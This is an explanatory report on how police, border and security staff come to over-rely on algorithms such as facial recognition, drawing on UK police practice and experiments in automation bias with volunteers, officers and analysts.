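# Overreliance on Policing and Security Algorithms: How It Arises, Fails and Can Be Exploited

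## What overreliance is and why it matters for security

Police officers, border guards, baggage screeners and security analysts now do part of their work with algorithms that compare faces, mark suspicious shapes in X-ray images, or rank alerts by how urgent they look. Suppose a detective runs a still from a shop's camera through a face search, the search returns the wrong name, and an officer arrests the person with that name. The software made the first mistake, but someone had to accept the result before the arrest, and in cases like this that person usually has some chance of finding out that it is wrong.

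Overreliance means accepting an algorithm's output when the available evidence should have led the operator to reject or check it. The operator is anyone who receives the output and decides what to do about it, including detectives and arresting officers as well as technicians. A bad outcome doesn't prove overreliance, and a good one doesn't rule it out. If an officer acts on a false match with no evidence against it and no practical way to check it, the fault lies in the tool. But an officer who dismisses a solid alibi because of a match has over-relied, even if the match turns out to be correct.

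In security work, overreliance on an algorithm can lead to people being wrongly detained or a weapon getting through a checkpoint. Some of the people the system is looking for also want it to fail.

### From image to arrest

The example here is British practice, because public bodies in Britain describe the path from image to arrest in some detail. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology, facial recognition software finds a face in the image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the algorithm rates the two images.

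A face recognition score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. In slides on face recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother gives a sample search in which the best candidate scores 3.142, although a probability cannot exceed 1. British police systems use a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the score easier to misread because 0.6 looks like 60%.

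Someone then has to decide which possible matches a person should review. A search has two settings for this, according to the National Physical Laboratory, the British measurement institute that tests these systems (NPL (2025)): how many top matches to return, and the threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Together they determine the candidate list, the ranked set of possible matches that a human reviews. In Grother's comparison of two policies, a threshold of zero gives the reviewer up to eight candidates, however poor their scores, while a threshold of 3.0 gives the reviewer one and excludes a runner-up that scored 2.998.

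Whether to use a threshold matters most when the person in the picture isn't in the database. An accurate system should then return nobody above the threshold, as NPL notes. Without a threshold, it returns eight people, all of them wrong. Even when the right person is in the database, a list of eight different people includes at least seven wrong ones.

Police can use the Police National Database to search for a face from an existing image (retrospective facial recognition). The database holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs and handles around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its algorithm. A specially trained operator compares the returned faces with the original by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and weighs all the available evidence. Police must treat the result as intelligence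 rather than evidence, and before acting they must seek evidence that links the person to the offence and does not come from the algorithm's output.

Two reviewers and a search for other evidence are supposed to catch a false match. The reviewers are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Their comparison is unusually hard because the algorithm picked this candidate out of millions for resembling the face in the image, and both reviewers are looking at the same two pictures. Only the search for other evidence draws on information beyond those pictures.

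Live facial recognition has a shorter path from alert to police action. The system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers standing nearby. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the officer on the ground decides whether to act and must have reasonable grounds before making an arrest. Officers have to do most of the checking in the street, with the person already in front of them.

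### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an operator's belief that a system will do what the operator expects, while reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the operator believes. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) class trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, and they distinguish it from reliance because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do.

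A detective can trust the face search but never run it for lack of time. People can also use tools they don't particularly trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Many did not think the tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

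The opposite of overreliance is ignoring good output, which Lee and See, following earlier work, call disuse. An example is an investigator who, after two face searches that produced no useful leads, discards a correct third result without reading it. Psychologists use a related term, algorithm aversion, for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperforms them. Both overreliance and disuse are failures of appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

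Automation bias and complacency are harder to separate. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, including correct information that contradicts it. A detective shows this bias by believing a face match over a bus ticket that places the suspect in another city. Complacency is when an operator stops watching the system closely enough to notice that it has failed. An officer who stops scanning the crowd because the cameras have caught everyone so far is complacent.

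Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from a review of experiments that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator looks at it and follows the system anyway.

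At least in pathology, experts sometimes show the strong form of overreliance, adopting an algorithm's answer against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an algorithm's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own figure for the algorithm's, which improved the answer 29 times and worsened it 38 times. With 29 good switches out of 67, this was hardly blind obedience, and because the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, they may have switched because they were sensibly unsure of themselves.

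The resulting mistakes come in two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when an officer arrests someone the system falsely matched. In a flight simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

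An error of omission occurs when someone misses something because the system did not flag it. According to the Home Office factsheet, live facial recognition has an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist. Roughly one in nine people on the watchlist therefore passes the camera without triggering an alert, and an officer who looks up only when an alert sounds will miss them.

### How dependence grows

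Much overreliance comes from systems usually being right. In 2024–25, by POST's figures, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system were true, or about one false alert in 208. An officer could work many deployments without seeing an error and would reasonably learn that alerts are right. The danger comes when one is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues ran an experiment on the first failure of an aid that had repeatedly worked, and separated wrong advice from missing advice. According to a lecture hosted by NASA, the more a system automates, the greater the benefit when it works and the greater the trouble when it doesn't.

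Workload adds to this. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when an operator's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Reducing workload would probably not eliminate the problem, because a review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the experts' errors larger when they wrongly deferred, but it did not make them do so more often.

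*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how operators lose practice when their work is automated. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge argues that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over from the computer is out of practice when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge says the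 person monitoring it has "an impossible task", because they have no good basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

Not all of this applies to policing. A reviewer who compares candidate faces every day is practising that skill, though only on pairs the algorithm chose. Skill at finding suspects through witnesses or local knowledge seems more likely to decline, but this is a guess based on her argument, and she offers no data on it. Her point about checking applies much better, because no reviewer can go through 19 million photographs to see whether the search missed a better candidate.

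*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats organisations as a source of automation bias, alongside users and design. In one of its examples, which did not involve AI, the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over its own sub-postmasters, and 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted.

British police forces are under some pressure to use face searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the police inspectorate told forces to adopt a rule that officers search images against the national database before closing an investigation, and commended the forces that searched most. The Home Office has since announced £115 million over three years for AI and automation in policing, which it expects to free 6 million hours a year. Careful checking takes time, so officers can feel an incentive to skip it even if nobody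 orders them to.

When tests showed that the national database's algorithm wrongly returned some demographic groups more often than others, the Home Office and police turned to training. They reissued the existing guidance and reminded staff to check results by eye. The Home Office also bought a new algorithm. The reminders may not work, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

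### Four ways output departs from what operators want

The most familiar kind of failure is ordinary error, in which a system works as designed, under normal conditions, and is sometimes wrong. The error rate depends heavily on the threshold. When analysts tested the national database's algorithm at a lower threshold, it returned false matches at a rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023 that tests of the Metropolitan Police's live system also found more false matches at lower thresholds, with an imbalance between demographic groups. An operator who knows only that the system is accurate does not know which threshold that accuracy applies to.

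Using a system outside the conditions it was tested in is a different problem, because its published accuracy may be sound and still not apply. POST reports that the error rate of live facial recognition rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment. Crowds, poor images and partly covered faces all reduce accuracy. Retrospective searches are less accurate with old custody photographs and poor CCTV footage, and many of the images come from CCTV.

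A system can also predict something other than what its users want to know. If a police force trains software on past arrests to forecast where crime will occur, the software learns to forecast where police make arrests, which depends on where they already patrol. Those forecasts could be very accurate and still mislead a commander who treats them as a map of crime. Face searches have a mild version of the same fault, because the score measures how alike two pictures look, while the officer wants to know who committed the offence.

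Lastly, someone could tamper with the input image, the photographs in the database, the watchlist, the software or the screen that displays the result. There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a British police system. POST cites a 2023 Alan Turing Institute report for the modest claim that police facial recognition is "not invulnerable to cyber threats". It adds that the National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in 2024–25, but that count covers every sector.

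### When the weak point is a habit

In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the points where someone can influence it to their advantage. If operators tend to accept what the screen shows, that tendency is part of the attack surface, along with the network ports and passwords that people usually think of.

If an attacker has probability *p* of getting a false result in front of the operator, and the operator has probability *a* of accepting it, the attack works with probability *p* × *a*. An operator who catches nine in ten planted results cuts that probability to a tenth of *p*, but one who accepts everything leaves it at *p*, so the human check provides no protection.

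The attacker may be able to raise *a*, the chance that the operator accepts an error, by striking during a busy shift or after a long, uneventful run of correct output. An image that fools the algorithm may also fool a person, so *a* for a skilled forgery could be well above the operator's usual rate of accepting errors. Errors of omission are even easier to exploit. If staff look only where the system directs them, an attacker can go unnoticed by preventing an alert, without having to convince anyone that a false output is correct.

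### The case for relying on the algorithm

The best argument against worrying about overreliance is that the algorithms are often better than unaided people, and sometimes do things people can't do at all. When the right person was in the gallery, the national database's algorithm returned a match in over 99% of test searches. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched with other photographs of himself, including one in sunglasses and one with his head turned 60 degrees. The slides show modern algorithms ranking the 2004 portrait first, with a high score. This is a demonstration with one man's photographs rather than a test, but no detective could do the same with paper files.

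Jovchevski and colleagues do not generally favour deference, but they accept that it can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, either at all or in a reasonable amount of time. Human intervention might then do harm. For example, an officer who overrode the Metropolitan Police's live alerts at random would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

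This is a strong argument for taking a live alert seriously and for stopping someone to ask a question. It is weaker for retrospective searches, where most of the names on a long candidate list must be wrong. The 99% figure also applies only when the right person is in the database, and the detective doesn't know whether they are. Average accuracy over thousands of cases also can't decide a case in which the officer knows of an alibi that the algorithm didn't take into account.

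Police pair the algorithm with a human reviewer, but a reviewer who accepts every result catches none of the algorithm's errors.

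## Experiments on people who compare faces and fingerprints with an algorithm's help

Reviewers in experiments almost always follow the algorithm on some cases and overrule it on others, but they are bad at judging when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this mostly with face matching, in which a person looks at two photographs of strangers and decides whether they show the same person. Unlike a detective, the researchers know the right answer for every pair, so they can count how often people accept a wrong answer from the algorithm and how often they reject a right one. Without the algorithm's help, volunteers typically got between a quarter and a third of the pairs wrong.

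### The print at the top of the list

An automated fingerprint search, like a retrospective face search, gives the examiner a ranked list of candidates. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint searches but shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

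In ordinary work, the top print is the most likely match, so it is reasonable for examiners to study it most closely. Their false matches are harder to excuse because they had the prints in front of them.

Some of this may have little to do with algorithms. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka also describe, Dror and Charlton (2006) showed fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before, this time adding a story that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

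### Does it matter that the advice comes from a computer?

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who got pairs of celebrity faces wrong. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces on paper, using a seven-point scale from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. One group saw only the faces. The other groups saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for another. For every pair, half of the people who saw labels saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels contained no information about whether the faces matched.

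The labels partly swayed volunteers' judgments. When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly matched them 25% of the time under a "same person" label and 17% of the time under a "different people" label. When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers correctly matched them 72% of the time under the "same person" label and 66% of the time under the "different people" label.

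The source made almost no difference. The gap in false matches was 8.7 percentage points for the computer and 8.3 for the human. Volunteers were nonetheless more likely to say they distrusted other people to identify someone (18% of those asked about people) than to say the same of computers (8% of those asked about computers). Apparent automation bias in this task may therefore be a more general tendency to lean towards someone else's earlier opinion. This could weaken the second check in British face searches, because the investigating officer already knows the operator's answer.

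Howard and colleagues also asked whether the labels made people look less carefully. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had suggested as much after finding a similar pull from labels that they had told participants to ignore. To separate careless looking from a change in standards, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which takes the rate of correct matches *H* and the rate of false matches *F* and computes two numbers:

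- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which measures how well someone tells same pairs from different ones;
- criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which measures how much resemblance someone demands before answering "same".

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With "same person" labels, *H* was 0.72 and *F* was 0.25, so sensitivity was about 1.25 and the criterion about 0.05. With "different people" labels, sensitivity was 1.38 and the criterion 0.27. The criterion clearly moved, while the uncertainty ranges for sensitivity overlapped. Howard and colleagues conclude that people kept looking at the faces but changed how alike two faces had to be before they judged them the same person.

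I would put less weight on the sensitivity result than they do, because 12 pairs per person is not many and overlapping ranges don't prove that nothing changed.

They also write in their abstract that the labels shifted judgements by a full step along the scale. In their analysis, that holds for the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by 0.39 of a step.

### Better than alone, worse than the algorithm

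Random labels are right half the time, but real systems are right far more often. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people advice that was usually correct. They ran five experiments with online volunteers in the UK, who each received £2.50. Volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown on screen. For the second set, a control group saw only a message that the computer was offline.

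The advice came from a real face recognition network, but the network got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers added errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real mistake would be most likely. They asked volunteers to correct the system when they thought it was wrong, and usually told them exactly how accurate it would be.

The percentages of pairs judged correctly were as follows.

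| Experiment and type of advice | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: yes/no answer | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| 1b: answer plus similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| 2a: good system, accuracy disclosed | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| 2a: poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| 2b: good system, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| 2b: poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
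| 3: system wrong on easy pairs | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| 3: system wrong on hard pairs | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

Accurate advice improved people's scores by roughly 7 to 10 points, while the control groups' scores did not change. But people with an accurate system never scored as high as the system would have alone.

That shortfall came mostly from people relying on the system too little, rather than too much. In experiment 1a, people with the system still made about 14 mistakes each in 84 pairs, although the system was wrong on only two pairs. Even if everyone had accepted both of the system's errors, the other 12 or so mistakes came from overruling a correct answer.

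Overreliance appears on the pairs that the system got wrong. In experiment 1a, people were less accurate on those pairs with the system's help than without it, by about 5 points when the photographs showed one person and 15 points when they showed two. These figures come from only four pairs of faces, so their exact sizes mean little.

Experiment 3 was a better test of whether people catch errors. Carragher and Hancock planted eight errors in the system's answers to each set of 84 pairs. For one group, the errors were on pairs that at least 89% of unaided people get right, and for another, on pairs that people often get wrong. The group with easy errors scored 82.9%, below the system's 90.5% and no better than the group with hard errors. The researchers had expected the group with easy errors to beat the system. That seems like a safe prediction, because someone who accepted all the correct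 answers and judged the eight wrong ones as well as unaided people do would score over 99%.

Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system gave the wrong answer, though by less than on the hard ones. In their abstract, Carragher and Hancock say that people often fail to correct these errors. In their discussion, they say only that people are not certain to correct them. The milder claim seems safer, because accuracy on easy pairs could drop noticeably while most people still caught the mistake. Even so, human reviewers are supposed to catch this kind of error.

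The results with the poor system suggest that people do not follow an algorithm blindly. The system was right only 54.8% of the time, yet its advice did not make people measurably worse at the task, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be correct on "most" trials. People apparently noticed that it was unreliable, though they had many chances to notice because it was wrong on nearly half of all pairs.

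### Trust and skill

If people reject so much good advice, those who trust the system more should do better with it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found this pattern in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. They first looked at 101 people from experiments 1a and 1b who had answered questions after the task. Those who would choose a computer as their next partner had improved by 12.9 points with the system's help, compared with 5.6 points for those who would choose a person.

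Since the questions came afterwards, people may have come to prefer the system because they did well with it. Carragher and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, and asked about trust before and after. People who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in themselves again gained more. On average, even people who trusted the system scored below it, although a few got every pair right.

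This is a weak argument for encouraging trust in general, since someone who always agreed with this system would score 95% without catching an error. The few people with perfect scores are more interesting, because they must have corrected all the system's errors without rejecting any of its correct answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who are better at matching faces gain more from an algorithm's help. In experiment 1a, Carragher and Hancock found no relationship between how well people did alone and how many percentage points they gained. That measure is a little unfair to skilled people, since someone who already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points.

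### When almost everyone is who they claim to be

In all the experiments so far, about half the pairs showed two different people. At a passport desk, nearly everyone is carrying their own passport, and people get worse at spotting impostors when impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

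Mueller and colleagues built a set of 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches, and chose the faces to reflect the ethnic mix of London, where their volunteers lived. The system got every pair right, and the researchers told volunteers it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. Volunteers judged each pair first on their own and then with the system's help. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

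Both kinds of output improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although anyone could have done so by agreeing with the computer every time.

People with yes/no output answered "match" more readily than people with scores, and so missed more mismatches. This bias was already visible in the first quarter of the task. They also adjusted their confidence by about the same amount whether the system's result was clear or borderline, since they couldn't tell which it was. People with scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score.

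In a third experiment, however, 111 people judged the same pairs without any computer, and their lean towards "match" was not significantly different from that of the yes/no group. So the bias may have come from the rarity of mismatches rather than from the yes/no answers, and the scores may then have reduced it. The comparison is also between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups. And because the system never made a mistake, these experiments can't show whether a score would help anyone catch one.

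Carragher and Hancock had earlier found that adding a score did not significantly improve accuracy. This is consistent with the later result, because a score can change which mistakes people make without changing how many.

Mueller and colleagues also measured how much of the possible improvement each person achieved, so that skilled people weren't at a disadvantage for having less room to improve. By this measure, people who did better alone made better use of the advice (a correlation of 0.37). A ten-question measure of trust in AI predicted nothing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trust findings of Carragher and colleagues, because general trust in AI is different from trusting a particular system more than your own judgment.

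### Masks and time pressure

People rely more on advice when they can see less. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues repeated the earlier Maryland task with 150 people. For some participants, they digitally added a mask to one face in each pair. The labels were again random.

Without masks, people wrongly matched two different faces 16% of the time when the pair was labeled "different people" and 21% when it was labeled "same person". With masks, those figures were 13% and 33%. Overall accuracy fell from about 80% without masks to between 63% and 70% with them, but people were just as confident in their answers, so they had little reason to check more carefully.

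In a follow-up by Barragan and colleagues, 497 people saw either masked pairs with advice or unmasked pairs without it. Those with advice were told that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The researchers report that making people aware of possible errors reduced the extra influence that masks had given the labels. This is encouraging, but the labels were random, so ignoring them would not make people less accurate on average. With a system that really was 95% accurate, the same warning might lead people to reject more correct answers, which they already do too often.

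Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited how long people could look. Their 129 online volunteers in the US saw 78 pairs of faces, 26 each for 2, 5 and 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final one. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, as the researchers had told participants, and made two errors at each viewing time.

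Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. The gain was about 15 percentage points at 2 seconds and 12 at 10 seconds, a small but statistically significant difference. People also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds, on 17.7% of pairs against 14.8% at 10. Much of this difference probably arose because they had made more mistakes before the advice, so an accurate system disagreed with them more often.

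It is unclear whether hurried people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy at every viewing time. The proportional drop was 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 31% at 10. This looks like what Hua and colleagues predicted, but the difference between viewing times was not statistically significant. The experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

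How sure people felt did seem to matter. On trials where the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7% of the time when they had called it definite. The figures were almost the same when the system was right, at 30% and 6.7%. All of these figures include trials on which the person already agreed with the system and had nothing to switch, so they don't directly measure how well people tell good advice from bad. They do suggest that people use their own confidence to decide when to defer, which works only to the extent that their confidence reflects their accuracy.

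Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier experiment with the same aim but a different face test. The results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected, sensibly, that the test had been too easy to leave much room for improvement, so they picked a harder one. They registered both experiments in advance and reported both. Still, only one of the two provides positive evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Volunteers also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, whereas reviewers at work usually can.

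### Random scores for innocent people

Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, tested people on a short candidate list rather than single pairs. They showed 149 online volunteers a surveillance image from a real investigation beside three candidates whom a face search had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes from the internet and presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned them "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

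The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average similarity rating was 4.21 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. But the scores did not change whom people identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest.

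Those 110 people, 73.8% of the sample, all accused an innocent man. The number is alarming, but it doesn't measure automation bias, because nobody did the task without scores and we can't know how many would have picked someone anyway. Being told that a face search had found these men may have been enough to make people assume that one of them was guilty, or people may have felt that the task called for an answer.

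Even the effect on ratings could be due to the order of the candidates rather than their scores. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, followed by 90 and then 84, so this design can't separate position from score. The fingerprint experiment suggests that position alone can influence people.

As an attention check at the end, volunteers had to pick out the true statements from six about what they had seen. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake, but only 21 of the 149 would have remained, so they kept everyone. They argue that inattentive participants usually weaken an effect, so the real biases could be larger. That is plausible, but inattention also makes the even split in identifications harder to interpret, because people who barely noticed the scores could hardly have acted on them.

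A candidate's criminal record influenced the volunteers more than a score did. In a second task with different faces, the researchers randomly gave one candidate a record of similar crimes, and 51.2% of the volunteers who picked someone picked him. But most of the volunteers were White, and the faces were all Black in this task and all White in the score task, so the difference between the tasks could come from the faces rather than from the kind of information.

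### From online volunteers to trained examiners

Nearly everyone in the face experiments was a member of the public doing a short task for a small payment. Specialist facial examiners are better at matching faces than the public and tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But many people who check faces for a living are not specialists. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores ranging from 57% to 95%. In another test, by White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), passport reviewers who used face recognition software every day looked through lists of eight candidates from a real system. Both the reviewers and a group of students made mistakes on more than half of the searches.

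People who are good at the task can also be biased. The fingerprint examiners were experienced, and the order of the list still affected them. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study by van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. So it seems reasonable to expect an algorithm's answer to have some influence on trained face reviewers. These experiments don't show how strong that influence is, or even whether it is stronger or weaker than the influence on volunteers. Professionals have more reason to be careful, but they have also spent months or years seeing the system get answers right, which may make them trust it more.

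The simulated systems also have limits. Carragher and Hancock planted errors on 2% to 10% of pairs in their accurate systems, because a volunteer who judges 84 pairs would otherwise never see one. The European border agency requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors, and an officer who meets an error that rarely might be much less ready for it. Real errors may also look different from planted ones, and some are more obvious to a person than a reversed answer on a borderline pair.

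The biggest difference between these experiments and police work is that the volunteers had almost nothing to go on except the photographs, while a detective can look for an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka's second task came closest of the face experiments to including one: one candidate was described as already being in prison when the robbery took place. About a quarter of the people who picked someone picked him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many of them noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

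## Experiments with police officers, baggage screeners, defence scenarios and cyber analysts

Unlike the volunteers in face-matching experiments, police officers have attended burglaries and robberies and have firm ideas about how suspects behave. They might use that knowledge to catch an algorithm's mistakes, or to decide which of its outputs to believe.

### Where would the robbers go?

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers an online task modelled on software the Dutch police were developing. Officers read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the suspects' escape route and recommended one of two places for the officer to go.

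The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which position they would expect to be right. Officers said that cash machine robbers nearly always escape along a motorway in a fast car, so a position near the motorway matched their judgement and the other position went against it. The researchers randomly varied which position the AI recommended and whether it gave a short explanation.

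Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched their judgement averaged about 5.3, while those that went against it averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Overall, trust was about 0.38 points lower when a recommendation conflicted with an officer's judgement, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.62. Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The odds that an officer followed a recommendation were about 28% higher for each extra point of trust, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 62%.

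Even recommendations that conflicted with officers' own judgement scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. By chance, the officers randomly assigned to get matching advice without an explanation also had more trust in technology generally than those assigned to get conflicting advice without one. The researchers thought this gap of less than 0.6 points was too small to matter, but it could be larger than the effect they were measuring.

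They also suggest that officers will be able to correct some of an AI system's errors. The experiment can't test this, because neither place was the right answer. An officer who ignored the AI and drove to the motorway may have corrected a mistake or made one. Another group of officers received no recommendation, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because they didn't bear on any of the hypotheses. That group might have shown how many officers would have gone to the motorway anyway.

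### Following only the advice that fits

Selective following means that an operator accepts an algorithm's output when it fits what they already believe and discounts it when it doesn't. This is easy to mistake for healthy scepticism because the operator sometimes overrules the algorithm.

Suppose an officer has to choose between two places, and the officer's hunch is right 80% of the time while the software is right 90% of the time. An officer who always defers to the software is right 90% of the time. One who follows the software only when it agrees with the hunch always acts on the hunch, and so is right 80% of the time and gains nothing from the software.

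The damage comes from cases where the officer and the software disagree. In this example, they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the software is right in 18 of those. A selective follower rejects the software's recommendation in all 18. Selective following keeps the officer's mistakes, which general deference would replace with the software's, and makes them look better supported. A supervisor who reads the file sees that the officer and the software reached the same conclusion, but not that the officer would have reached it whatever the software recommended.

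The two failures also need different remedies. Telling officers to use their own judgement might help those who defer to everything, but it would encourage selective followers, who already use their own judgement, to keep doing so.

Selective following can also be unfair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), whose work Selten and colleagues discuss, showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. People did not follow the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, people tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

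A police force that tracks only how often its officers overrule a face search might find the overall rate reassuring and miss that they do so mostly when the suspect is white. If the algorithm also produces more false matches for Black people, as the British national database's algorithm did at a low threshold, officers would be checking its results least for the people it misidentifies most often.

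### Friend or enemy?

Military staff increasingly get advice from software too. American commanders have reportedly used the Maven system in the war against Iran to get in minutes targeting information that once took hours or days. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how members of the public handle a simple version of such advice. Its participants were roughly 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

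Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and something in the picture hid part or all of a feature. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly described the team member as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

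People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. The harder rounds had both less time and better hidden features, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Describing the AI as well tested added only 1.7 points. People switched most for the human when the advisers were well tested, but more for the AI when the advisers were still in testing.

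Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to get it about right. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners tend to overrate what they know. The researchers measured background with an index that combines how much people knew about AI, how familiar it was to them, and whether they had used it or written code. In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice is 20% for people with the least background, peaks at 25%, and falls to 16% for people with the most.

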